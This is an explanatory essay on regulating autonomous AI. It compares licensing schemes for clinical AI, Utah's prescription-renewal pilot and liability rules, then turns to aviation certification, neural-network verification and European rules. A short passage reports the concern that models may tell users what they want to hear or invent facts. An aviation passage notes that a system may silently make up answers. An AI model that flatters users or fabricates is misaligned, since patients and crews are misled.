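Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorsed the approach and proposed a number for one of the thresholds in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, which the medical journal JAMA published on 29 April 2026. They want licensing above all for "agentic" systems, which set their own goals, plan the steps and carry them out without human supervision.

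In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman described how the scheme would work for a model providing primary care in a rural clinic that had lost most of its doctors. The model would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialty examination. It would then treat a set number of patients in the clinic while human clinicians reviewed the cases. If it performed adequately, it would receive a licence for a defined scope in that setting. It might be allowed to take a patient's history and suggest what to do next, for example, but need a clinician to approve any prescription. The licence would last one or two years, and the model would be monitored continuously.

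A median requirement is based on human performance, but it is stricter than the one the states apply to people. About half of human candidates score below the median, and most of them still pass and go on to practise. Whoever ran the scheme would also need to get the underlying Step 1 scores from the examiners, because candidates have received only a pass or a fail since 2022.

However, the figure applies only to the examination. For the period in the clinic, where the system could harm someone, the standard is "adequate performance", which still has to be defined. The system must also hand over any case that looks serious or falls outside its scope, but a model could do very well on ordinary patients without being able to recognise such cases.

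The two teams disagree about the examination. Twelve days before the JAMA article appeared, Bressman wrote that passing a board-style examination was "no longer a meaningful benchmark". He argued that a model may excel at test questions and still invent facts, tell users what they want to hear, or vary unpredictably with real patients. His own proposal includes examinations designed around these risks. The most precise number in either proposal applies to the board-style examination, which would be the least informative test if he is right that scores are a poor guide to performance with patients.

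The proposals also differ in what they would license. Bressman and colleagues would license the base model and leave the local setting to each hospital, while Bergman and colleagues would license a particular model in a particular setting. When Penn LDI asked about a recent White House order on voluntary government review of powerful models before release, Bergman explained that such a review examines the model, but the clinical risk arises where somebody deploys it. He cited the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital tool for predicting a dangerous response to infection, to show that a vendor's good results don't guarantee good results in a hospital's own patients.

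Licensing a medical AI separately for each setting gives better evidence but takes more work. A company serving 1,000 clinics would need 1,000 supervised deployments, unless the regulator accepted that some clinics were similar enough to share one.

Bergman's case for autonomy is that helping existing doctors work faster can't make up a shortfall of tens of thousands of them, and may exhaust those who remain. Only systems that handle some care with little or no supervision would add capacity. This could support a lower standard, since some of the patients he has in mind now wait weeks or drive for hours. He and his co-authors don't make that argument, and ask for the median score.

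One proposal would have Congress create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services, funded by developer fees. Specialty boards and the bodies that accredit hospitals and medical training would help set its benchmarks. The office's findings on competence would bind the states, which would still control scope of practice, supervision and enforcement. Creating the office would require a statute because an executive order cannot override state law.

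### Prescription renewals in Utah

Without waiting for a federal office, Utah allowed a company called Doctronic to have its software autonomously renew prescriptions for stable, long-term conditions. The state did this under its regulatory sandbox, which lets companies try out products under relaxed rules. Bressman concedes that renewing prescriptions is less risky than diagnosis or surgery, but says that no regulator had previously let an AI system prescribe independently.

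Utah and Doctronic defend the pilot's legal basis by arguing that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. Bressman replies that the software meets the FDA's definition of a device. As of April 2026, the agency had not commented publicly on the pilot, and Doctronic said the two had not been in contact.

He also objects that companies define their own benchmarks, persuade a regulator that these are good enough, and start treating patients before studying the results, which they promise to do later. He compares this to American medicine before 1910, when the Flexner Report exposed how widely medical schools differed in quality. States issue medical licences separately today, but they all rely on similar requirements from national bodies, and no such common standard exists for AI.

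In July 2026 a group of organisations wrote to the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the state bodies that license and discipline doctors. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) argues that independent evidence of safety in renewing long-term medication "remains limited". Supporters of the pilot could answer that a pilot is needed to gather that evidence. This is a fair reply while a supervising doctor catches the errors, but a weaker one once the software acts alone.

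Prescription renewals are among the easier clinical decisions to write requirements for. A state could list the eligible drugs, forbid dose changes, and require a recent blood test for drugs that need one. The lack of a specification is therefore a weaker reason to license AI for renewals than for diagnosis. These rules would still allow a renewal for a patient whose new symptom makes the drug unsuitable, unless the software asked about new symptoms.

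By summer 2026 Utah had a law allowing AI to prescribe some drugs, according to Penn LDI, and other states were considering more than 250 bills on AI. But slides on a State of Utah website list scope of practice, supervision and liability as unresolved, and note that no regulatory category exists for systems that behave like partly supervised practitioners.

The federal bill, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would amend the main federal law on food, drugs and devices so that AI systems could prescribe drugs with a state's approval. Bressman reads the bill as a sign that current law does not clearly permit this. It was still in committee in April 2026 and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

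### The Cicero Institute's model bill

The most ambitious legislation is a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. It would create a new kind of health care provider, a company licensed by the state to deliver clinical services through AI. The institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* (January 2026) presented this as a way to deploy highly autonomous systems "without waiting for multi-year federal device clearances". The institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) also argues that insurers have no means of paying an unlicensed AI service, so companies either charge patients directly, which shuts out poorer people, or sell to existing providers.

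Azra Bihorac, a physician, examined version 2.1 of the bill, dated 25 September 2026, in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). Under the bill, a company new to the scheme would get a two-year provisional licence and would move to a full one when its performance equalled or exceeded that of "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". The most autonomous class of system could diagnose, treat and prescribe without a human reviewing each case.

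The "reasonably prudent" standard resembles the one courts use in negligence cases. A court decides from the facts of the case whether a doctor acted reasonably towards one patient. A regulator deciding on a full licence has to judge performance over thousands of patients, and would need to decide which cases to count and how many errors a prudent provider makes. The bill thus bases its requirement on human performance, but uses a legal standard that doesn't translate directly into an error rate.

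Its method of proof is much weaker than that of either academic proposal. The state has 90 days to decide on an application. If it misses the deadline, the company automatically receives a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. The deadline guards against regulatory delay, and the licence is only provisional, but an understaffed agency could still end up licensing an autonomous prescriber on evidence that no outsider had examined. Neither software certification nor operator licensing would allow this.

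The bill would also make later restrictions difficult. An advisory board appointed by the governor would have to approve, by a two-thirds majority, any rule that materially narrowed what an AI provider may do, and no other licensing board could restrict reliance on these services. In operator licensing, the authority's power to narrow or withdraw permission makes up for thin initial evidence, but this bill would limit that power while also requiring little evidence at the start.

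Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions in 2026 and passed neither. Iowa's *House Study Bill 766* would have set up a "board of autonomous medical practice". The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which supplies state legislators with model bills, has posted a draft *Clinical AI Services Act* built on the same licence. The draft becomes official ALEC policy only if the council's board approves it. Bihorac expects more such bills in the 2027 sessions.

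In Britain, a national commission on regulating AI in health care took up the question and published its report on 10 September 2026. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the bodies that regulate British health professionals, quickly supported it in *PSA welcomes National AI Commission report* (2026). Regulators of practitioners are therefore taking part in the debate in Britain too.

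### Objections from doctors and medical boards

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, opposes licensing AI as a physician. At its June 2026 meeting, delegates received a resolution to prohibit AI from practicing medicine independently (AMA, 2026). The policies they adopted describe AI as an assistive tool and rule it out as an autonomous decision-maker. According to a news report reposted in Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), the association's leaders must now press for laws requiring AI tools to work "at the direction of the treating physician" and to have auditable data showing that they are safe and effective.

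By November the AMA had stated its position in the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". An accompanying statement distinguishes AI as a tool that supports health care from the practice of medicine.

It is not obvious where that line runs. In August 2026, Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* reported on an article claiming that generative AI "rivals or outperforms" doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, replied that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, which he called an art. This may be a good description of medicine, but it gives a regulator little guidance. If a system can take a history, make the diagnosis and choose the treatment, somebody has to decide whether it does so safely, whether or not that counts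 as practicing medicine.

The AMA's more detailed work is closer to the licensing proposals than its headline suggests. In October 2026 it published a framework for AI that takes on clinical functions, under which a system must earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it by performing well. Nonalgorithmic reports that the framework uses the word "licensure", which a footnote defines as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity" and distinguishes from a licence to practise medicine. But Bressman and Bergman also want permission for defined functions, granted on evidence and open to withdrawal, so they and the AMA largely agree on the method of proof.

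They do differ on autonomy and on who should be in charge. A system that works at the direction of the treating physician could not staff Bergman's rural clinic, which may not have one. The AMA has also called for the FDA to oversee generative AI according to risk, which an AMA statement presents as a way to protect patients while supporting innovation in medical devices. The association would therefore keep these systems within the framework that Bressman considers unsuitable for them.

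Doctors have a professional and financial interest in the outcome, and under the Cicero Institute's bill, oversight must not serve "the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions". Nonalgorithmic answers that the bill's cap on damages and its limits on regulators serve the interests of AI companies. Both interests are a reason to prefer published, independent measurements to assurances from either side, though neither interest shows whether a given system is safe.

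The state medical boards have moved more slowly. A 2024 report by their federation, FSMB (2024), focused on doctors who use AI and stressed human accountability. In May 2026, as states began setting up sandboxes, the federation assigned a group of experts to draft recommendations or model guidelines on regulating AI in medical practice (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026) reported the result on 8 December 2026. The federation wants closer oversight of tools that deliver medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription, and would hold them to the standards expected of physicians. Each state board can decide whether to adopt the recommendations. If many do, software like Doctronic's would have to meet a human baseline set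 by the boards that already discipline doctors.

Other critics reject the idea of a machine as a practitioner. Nurses and doctors quoted in *Healthcare workers warn*, from the AFT, a union of teachers and health workers, fear that the Cicero bill would weaken patient protections and erode the human relationships that good care depends on. The consumer group Public Citizen argues that no AI system takes on the ethical duties of a profession. It has asked the federation to insist that a licensed clinician remain answerable for every diagnosis, treatment recommendation and prescription. Nonalgorithmic similarly argues that a doctor's licence binds a person whom a board can question about a decision.

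Bressman and colleagues partly answer this with their digital boards, which could demand changes to a model or withdraw it from use. Those powers would protect future patients but would not give a patient someone to question about why the software acted as it did. It is also doubtful that penalties on a developer can replace the pressure a doctor feels. Public Citizen's rule has a different drawback, since it would confine AI to places with enough clinicians to answer for it.

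### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose that software renews a blood pressure drug for a patient whose latest test shows failing kidneys, and the patient comes to harm. The proposals would place the liability differently:

| Proposal | Who is liable |
|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | The supervising clinician and the institution, for restricted licences and higher-risk functions; the developer, where the system has more autonomy |
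| AMA liability brief, October 2026 | The developer for design, the health system for where and how it uses the software, the doctor for judgement that he or she could meaningfully exercise |
| Cicero Institute model bill | The licensed company, which must carry insurance; in the sandbox, a cap limits damages for harm such as pain and suffering |
| New York Senate Bill 7263 | The business that owns, operates or deploys the chatbot |

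Under the AMA's rule, responsibility depends on what went wrong. The clinic would be responsible if its record system never passed on the test result, the developer if the software received the result but failed to use it, and the doctor if they dismissed a clear warning. The AMA argues that clear accountability protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Finding the cause takes time and access to technical records, but the rule gives each party a reason to fix the part it controls.

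Bressman and colleagues would look first at the terms of the licence. The developer would be liable, because the software renewed the drug autonomously and the task is fairly low in risk. This is simpler for the patient. It also means that developers are liable mainly for lower-risk functions, while clinicians and hospitals are liable for the dangerous ones. That division is reasonable if the supervising doctor can check the output. A doctor with ten seconds to approve each recommendation cannot, and would be liable for errors that only the developer could have prevented.

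Doctors had raised this worry before anyone proposed a licence. In 2024 Law360 reported that Jesse Ehrenfeld, then the AMA's president, had complained that a new federal rule on discrimination left only the clinician liable for harm from a biased algorithm. He also had reservations about the medical boards' principles, and thought responsibility should fall on whoever was best placed to reduce the harm.

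The Cicero bill requires each company to name a doctor as medical director, but that doctor would not automatically be professionally liable for what the AI does. The patient's claim would be against the company, and the required insurance should cover it. Insurance could also produce some evidence of reliability, because insurers would raise premiums for systems that kept harming people. In the early years, however, insurers would have few claims on which to base premiums.

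Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, describes a bill that would instead bar chatbots from giving substantive advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it, and would let people sue over violations. The State Senate had advanced the bill by March 2026. The bill offers no licence that a chatbot could earn, so such advice would be unlawful however reliable the chatbot was. Companies that only license the underlying technology to the chatbot's owner would be exempt, even if the fault lay in the model.

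Whatever the rule, a patient has to find out what happened before making a claim. The July letter to the medical boards warns that some AI vendors give themselves broad protection in their contracts, and that patients may struggle to obtain records. In the kidney case, the patient would need records showing whether the test result reached the software.

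## The case for applying software standards to narrow tasks

People who would keep software standards for AI want more systems to do a single narrow task, like the tool that only picks out lung lesions. They accept that nobody can write a complete specification for driving or general medicine, and they would limit AI to narrower tasks until somebody can.

Lohn preferred software standards even for jobs that people associate with human operators. He wrote that the procedures for operators "were designed for humans and are not easily applied to AI". His main reason was that pilots differ from one another, and an authority has neither the time nor the money to test each one in depth. Copies of a trained model are identical, so testers can spend the whole budget on one. They can put it through a million simulated landings, find the one that went wrong, and rerun it without the fog. A human candidate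 would be tired by then and would remember the first attempt. Lohn conceded that identical copies also share the same flaws.

Lohn did not think that the AI of 2020 could meet the standards. The best image classifiers of the time mislabeled more than one image in ten on their first guess. A system that classifies ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, could make only one mistake in 36 million images if it were to fail just once in a thousand hours, the rate listed for aviation's level D. Classifiers have improved since then, and this calculation is strict because it counts every wrong label as a failure. A car that misreads one frame gets another a tenth of a second later, though the new frame looks much like the old one and may well lead to the same mistake. Lohn concluded that engineers would have to design systems that stay safe when their AI components fail.

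### The FAA's rule against personification

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first published in July 2024, takes the same side for different reasons. One of its seven principles is to treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". The agency argues that personifying software obscures who is responsible for it. When automation takes over a job, responsibility for doing that job safely moves from the operator to the designer, who must then specify which duties remain with people. A crew that thinks of the software as a colleague may assume that the software carries some of the responsibility.

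The FAA also worries about what pilots will expect when the software malfunctions. A program may do a pilot's job in normal conditions but fail in ways no pilot would, and the crew cannot reason with it. The agency therefore describes AI as able to perform autopilot functions, but not as a copilot.

This is a good argument against treating software as a member of the crew, but it is weaker against licensing. The medical proposals do not make the machine responsible for anything. Bressman and colleagues, for instance, would shift liability to the developer as a system gains autonomy. An authority can give a company revocable permission for a stated use without assuming that the company's software resembles a person. Supporters of licensing have a harder time answering the point about malfunctions, because an examiner who passes a candidate on a short test is assuming that the candidate will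 make familiar kinds of mistakes.

The FAA would apply its existing requirements to AI "except where they are found to be inadequate". Those requirements oblige manufacturers to show that equipment performs its intended function and that any failures are tolerable. They do not depend on how the equipment was built, so the agency expects them to work for trained networks too. However, it finds the more detailed guidance on how to demonstrate compliance inadequate. The agency would therefore keep aviation's required level of reliability and look for a new way to prove that equipment meets it.

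### Making a task narrow enough

Suppose a company wants to use a camera and a neural network to help guide aircraft to a runway. Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues from Mälardalen University and the Swedish aircraft maker Saab worked through this example in *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2020). The task as stated is far too broad to specify, but the company can narrow it in several ways.

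Developers can limit a system's operating domain. An aircraft system might operate only in daylight and clear weather, at a list of airports whose runways appear in its training data. Lohn's equivalent for cars is to keep them in dry, sunny places and away from snow. Developers have to define the domain carefully, but the European regulator asks for this definition without explaining how to write it.

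*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, offers a method that uses one domain for the whole system and another for the AI component inside it.

A limit on the domain helps only if somebody notices when the aircraft has left it. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that an AI system may stop answering at the edge of its domain, or make up an answer without alerting the crew. A narrow domain also does not make exhaustive testing possible. Forsberg and colleagues consider images of 512 by 512 pixels. Each pixel can take about 17 million colours, so the number of possible images has nearly 1.9 million digits.

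The company can also split the function into parts. The network might only locate the runway in the picture, while conventional software, verified in the usual way, works out the aircraft's position. The task can be divided by phase of flight too, because different mistakes are dangerous at different times. Far from the airport, the dangerous error is mistaking a motorway for a runway. Close to the ground, the system must not miss an obstacle, but Forsberg and colleagues point out that it hardly matters whether it calls a fire engine a car. Testers can therefore set a strict limit on false runways in the first phase and on missed obstacles in the second, and tolerate harmless errors.

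Requirements of this kind state what must never happen without defining the ideal output, which makes them much easier to write. A person must still recognise a motorway in a picture to apply the rule "never line up with a motorway". The FAA has been working with NASA on a scheme under which developers must provide evidence of three "overarching properties": that they have captured what the product is supposed to do (intent), that it does this (correctness), and that it causes no unacceptable harm (innocuity). The agency considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. A trained network can misbehave in ways that nobody anticipated, and a list of prohibitions doesn't cover those.

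A runtime monitor can catch some of these cases. Forsberg and colleagues propose using several monitors of different designs. One would detect hardware glitches, another would detect images unlike the training data, and others would be meant to reduce false alarms and missed objects. In an earlier experiment they describe, a small second network detected hardware errors in a larger one that was reading road signs. The monitor was small enough to run in triplicate with little overhead, but it was also a trained network, so it would need assurance too.

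The FAA asks why, in such arrangements, a system that can guarantee safe performance is only the backup. For a landing aid, the backup can be safe without being useful. An aircraft can usually abandon a landing and climb away safely, but it still has to land. Monitors therefore work best where a simple safe action exists and the system needs it only occasionally. In many driver-assistance systems, the safe action is to hand control to the driver, and Lohn expects detecting unfamiliar inputs to become less valuable as automation removes that option. Monitors also make mistakes. In a comparison that Forsberg and colleagues cite, the methods that rejected more of a network's wrong answers also rejected more of its right ones.

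Finally, the company can freeze the network after training. The FAA calls a frozen network "learned AI" and one that keeps changing in service "learning AI". A frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, so earlier test results still apply. The company can collect data in service and train a better version, but must assure that version before installing it. This limits how often it can update the network, and a flaw that engineers have already fixed in the laboratory may remain in aircraft in service. Nobody can check every version of a learning AI, because the system may change between flights. In 2024 the FAA expected the assurance of such systems to remain at an early research stage for more than three years. Tate and colleagues were willing to license learning AI on the condition that it was retested.

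### Proving what a network will do

For a frozen network with a few well-understood inputs, engineers can sometimes go beyond testing and prove a property. They write it in this form, where f is the network:

For every input x in region X, the output f(x) lies in set Y.

A program called a solver then searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y. If the solver shows that there isn't one, the property holds for every input in X, including those nobody tested.

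The search is possible because most of these networks have a simple structure. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. It is therefore either on or off, and once the solver has fixed which neurons are on, the rest is ordinary linear arithmetic. Take a toy network with one input x, between 0 and 2, and two neurons:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 1)

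y = a − b

Suppose that the output y must never exceed 1.5. The solver starts with rough limits. Since a lies between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, y could be as high as 2, so these limits don't prove the property. They are too loose because they don't account for b being 1 whenever a is 2. The solver therefore splits the problem into two cases, depending on whether neuron b is on. If x is 1 or less, b is off and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is more than 1, b is on and y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The output never exceeds 1, so the solver has proved the property for infinitely many inputs by checking two cases.

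Every extra neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Solvers avoid checking most of them individually because the rough limits often settle a large group at once, but the worst case is still infeasible.

Researchers have used a set of 45 neural networks, each with 300 neurons, as a test case since 2017. The networks come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that originally stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. Researchers trained them to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. Each network takes the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, along with the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

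In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked these networks with a solver of the same name. Under one property, a network must not prefer "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost dead ahead and flying nearly straight at the drone, with both aircraft moving fast. The solver proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied. Under another, a network that has already advised a weak left turn must repeat that advice or advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far above or below. The solver found inputs for which a network did neither, and random sampling of the same region might never have found them.

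Verifiers have since handled much larger networks. In 2022 the annual competition for these tools, VNN-COMP, included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, while each collision-avoidance network has about 13,000. However, verifying a larger network does not always mean proving more. The properties for the classifier concerned small changes to the pixels of particular photographs. Such a proof may show that the classifier still recognizes a runway in one picture after slight interference, but it does not cover other pictures. A huge network may also be easier to verify over a tiny range of inputs than a small network over a wide range.

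The collision-avoidance networks suit this method because their inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can write down a dangerous region in a line or two. Nobody can do the same for all images that contain a pedestrian. A proof also applies only to the network the solver examined. Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on an aircraft's more limited hardware. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, warn that this conversion can introduce subtle differences.

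### AI that writes conventional code

A newer approach keeps the neural network out of the finished product. Engineers write a specification, and an AI model writes an ordinary program and a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification. A much simpler program then checks each step of the proof. If the model makes a mistake, the check fails and the engineers discard the code. They do not need to know how the model works, because they rely on the checker.

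Models were already fairly good at writing formally verified programs in 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, published in September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues gave models thousands of formal specifications. The models produced verified programs for 82% of those in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and 27% of those in Lean, a more demanding language.

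Regulators have begun to accommodate such tools. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggested to a conference of aviation authorities that an AI tool may need no approval of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool needs approval in proportion to the risk. The FAA holds companies responsible for their evidence however they produce it. It gives high priority to research on using language models for software development, testing and requirements tracing, but warns that a model may invent material.

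Lohn's formula for automatic braking shows both the strength of this approach and its limit. An AI model could write the code, and the checker could confirm that it obeys the formula for every speed and distance. On a dry road, at 20 metres per second, the car starts to brake at 35 metres. If a wet road halves the deceleration, it needs 60 metres, so it starts to brake 25 metres too late even though the proof that the code obeys the formula is still valid.

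Rushby traced almost all failures of flight software to bad requirements. If he is right, proving code correct strengthens the part of the process that was already working, and its main benefit in aviation may be lower cost. In fields where ordinary programming errors are common, it could improve safety a good deal. It cannot help with tasks that have no specification, such as recognising pedestrians.

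### Combining unreliable components

Engineers who must use a fallible network can install a second component in case the first one fails. Lohn points out that carmakers may meet the highest automotive grade, D, with two components of grade B, or grade C with one of grade A and one of grade B, provided the two are properly independent.

The proviso matters a great deal. Suppose that each of two components fails once in 100 uses, and that the system fails only if both do. If the failures are independent:

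P(both fail) = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 uses

Now suppose that a tenth of each component's failures have a cause that disables the other one too. This common cause arises once in 1,000 uses. Each component also fails independently nine times in 1,000, so:

P(both fail) ≈ 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011, or about once in 900 uses

Because a tenth of the failures share a cause, the system fails about eleven times as often as the simple multiplication suggests, and adding a third component barely helps. Three fully independent components would fail together once in a million uses, but with the shared cause they still fail together about once in 1,000, because it disables all of them.

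Two networks trained on the same photographs are likely to share more than a tenth of their failures. If none of the photographs shows a runway under snow, neither network will have been trained on one. Two cameras in the same fog also fail together, even if their software is very different. Forsberg and colleagues think a landing aid for bad weather would probably need several types of sensor, such as ordinary and infrared cameras, since no single type can see through snow, fog and heavy rain. A camera with a neural network and a radar with a written rule should share fewer causes of failure, but developers have to measure how many they share rather than assume it from the block diagram.

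European regulators have been reluctant to give credit for this kind of design. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, EASA won't relax any of the requirements of a network's assigned level just because the network is one part of a larger system.

### Broken links between requirements and networks

In conventional development, engineers can trace each piece of code back to a requirement for the aircraft. The FAA admits that a trained network breaks this link. At the lowest level of detail, the network is perhaps thousands of weights that do basic arithmetic, and nobody can trace any one of them to a requirement. The agency says its existing guidance for software and complex hardware "is not adequate" for learned AI.

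The usual coverage tests are also much less informative for neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so one test can achieve 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing. The FAA adds that engineers may struggle to analyse how a network's failures would affect the aircraft, because they may not be able to identify its abnormal behaviour.

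In 2024 the agency thought that regulators might agree on assurance methods for the more critical uses of learned AI within three to five years. At a September 2026 conference, EASA also acknowledged that passing requirements down from one level to the next may not fully describe how a system that learned from data will behave. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, still found uncertainty about how to certify these technologies with confidence.

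The approach has had one clear success, on a very easy case. Collins Aerospace developed a tool that recommends a cruising altitude, using a compact neural network in place of a computationally heavy algorithm. Pilots can ignore the recommendation, so the tool is only level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, an account of the training data and process, and test results against the requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that Collins and the FAA agreed on how this evidence would satisfy the existing rules, and that the FAA recorded the agreement in a formal paper.

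This supports the argument for narrow tasks, but it also shows how much the narrowness helped. A conventional algorithm could already work out a good altitude, so testers could compare the network with it. The FAA plans to study three uses of networks: solving equations more quickly, recognising features in an image, and perceiving the space around an aircraft. The Collins tool is the first kind. For the other two, testers usually have no algorithm that gives the right answer.

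### The draft aviation standard

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Its draft standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition will cover only networks that developers train on labelled examples and freeze before use. It will not apply to components above level C, the middle of aviation's five grades.

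The draft leaves the broken links inside the network as they are and draws a boundary around the model and the software that prepares its data, calling the two together a "machine learning constituent". Engineers write requirements for the constituent as they would for any other part. Inside the boundary, they control the training data instead of tracing code. They set quality criteria for the data, keep the training and test sets separate, and verify the trained model against its requirements. They then convert the model into flight software, check that the conversion has preserved its performance, and return to the ordinary standards for software and hardware.

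Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. The new process adds a second V for data and training, which makes it W-shaped. EASA's guidance has the same structure and centres on "learning assurance", which means planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process. Bezzecchi and colleagues list what EASA would expect to see, including a numerical bound on how well the network generalises beyond its test data and enough documentation to reconstruct how the developers produced each version.

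The committee members insist that this remains a software standard. They wrote that "once deployed, an ML model is software", and that it is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Yet they also describe their approach as performance-based, with thresholds for acceptable error. A network that misses one runway in 10,000 is "correct" only because somebody decided in advance to accept that rate, and testers establish the rate by trying the network on a sample. This looks much like an examination, although a much longer one than any pilot sits, so people who want software standards and people who want licences disagree less on this point than they seem to.

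According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA instead objects that the draft puts too much weight on the development process and not enough on the resulting network. It wants applicants to set requirements for the finished network and provide evidence on each, including how closely the output matches the expected answer, how much error to expect in use and with what statistical confidence, how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. Rushby asked how evidence about a careful process could show a low rate of failure, and the FAA is now in effect asking the committee the same question. With conventional software, a regulator could at least point to decades of service in which careful processes had produced reliable products, but networks in aircraft have no such record.

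Progress has been slow. The first ballot, in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting material, including worked examples of how to apply the standard, is due in June 2027. The committee plans a later edition for techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

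### The European proposals

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI on 10 November 2025, partly to comply with the EU's AI Act. They cover assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work alongside them. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

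The proposal relies on most of the narrowing techniques. Developers would have to define an operating domain, show that their data represent it, set performance measures, and watch for deviations once the system was flying. They could not let the system learn in service. EASA told Halldale that it would also initially limit how critical an AI system's function could be. These restrictions would not relax the required level of safety. EASA says that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations", and concentrates on the extra evidence that AI makes necessary.

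EASA also sorts systems by how much authority they have, from assistance at level 1, through cooperation under human oversight at level 2, to advanced automation at level 3. Limiting a system's authority is another way to keep it narrow. According to Ryan, one product shown at EASA's September conference helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty when making decisions. That task is open-ended, and no one could list the correct output for every situation. Its maker's answer is that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". The safety of such a tool depends on whether a busy pilot will question its advice, and EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

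The European Cockpit Association would go further, keeping all operational authority with people and holding AI to the same standards as any other aircraft system. It considers black boxes unsuitable for safety-critical work. Its demand is consistent with the rules for conventional software, though pilots have an obvious interest in the outcome. If regulators enforced it literally, they would exclude most neural networks, since engineers cannot trace what the individual weights do. The draft standard and EASA's proposal both allow less than full traceability in return for limits on where and how the network operates.

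EASA (2026) is already looking beyond those limits. Its new draft technical guidance, released in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning and level 3 systems, where the human user may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August. Approval is probably much further away. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA did not expect to approve any level 2 system before 2035, or any system whose decisions people cannot override before 2050.

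The cap at level C is a more immediate obstacle to replacing a pilot. A pilot's mistake can destroy the aircraft, so software that took over the whole job would include level A functions, which the draft standard cannot be used to approve. Researchers have started to work on this. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies the overarching properties to an AI-assisted system that lines an aircraft up with the runway, and treats it as level A from the start.

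## The case for a human performance target with engineering evidence

Nobody can write a complete rule for recognising a pedestrian, but road authorities know roughly how often human drivers hit one. People who would combine the two traditions would make that human record the minimum standard for a machine doing the same task, and would have engineers prove that the machine meets it, using hazard analysis, simulation, track tests and data from the road. The requirement applies to results over millions of miles rather than to each manoeuvre.

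Regulators have taken the idea of a human performance target furthest for road vehicles. Britain, the United Nations and the European Union have all put a human standard into their rules or draft rules. They differ on which human driver to use as the standard, and only the EU suggests a death rate.

### The careful and competent driver in British law

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Britain's transport secretary must publish safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the roads safer with the vehicles than without them. The UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened in June, contains ten draft principles. The draft sets the standard at matching careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. The government argues that such drivers are already better than average,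 because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

The government considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but decided against it. No company yet runs self-driving vehicles at scale in Britain, and trials would be too small to show whether a vehicle had met the target. Some police forces' collision records are unreliable. The minister also has to decide before the vehicles have driven many miles, so collision figures would come too late.

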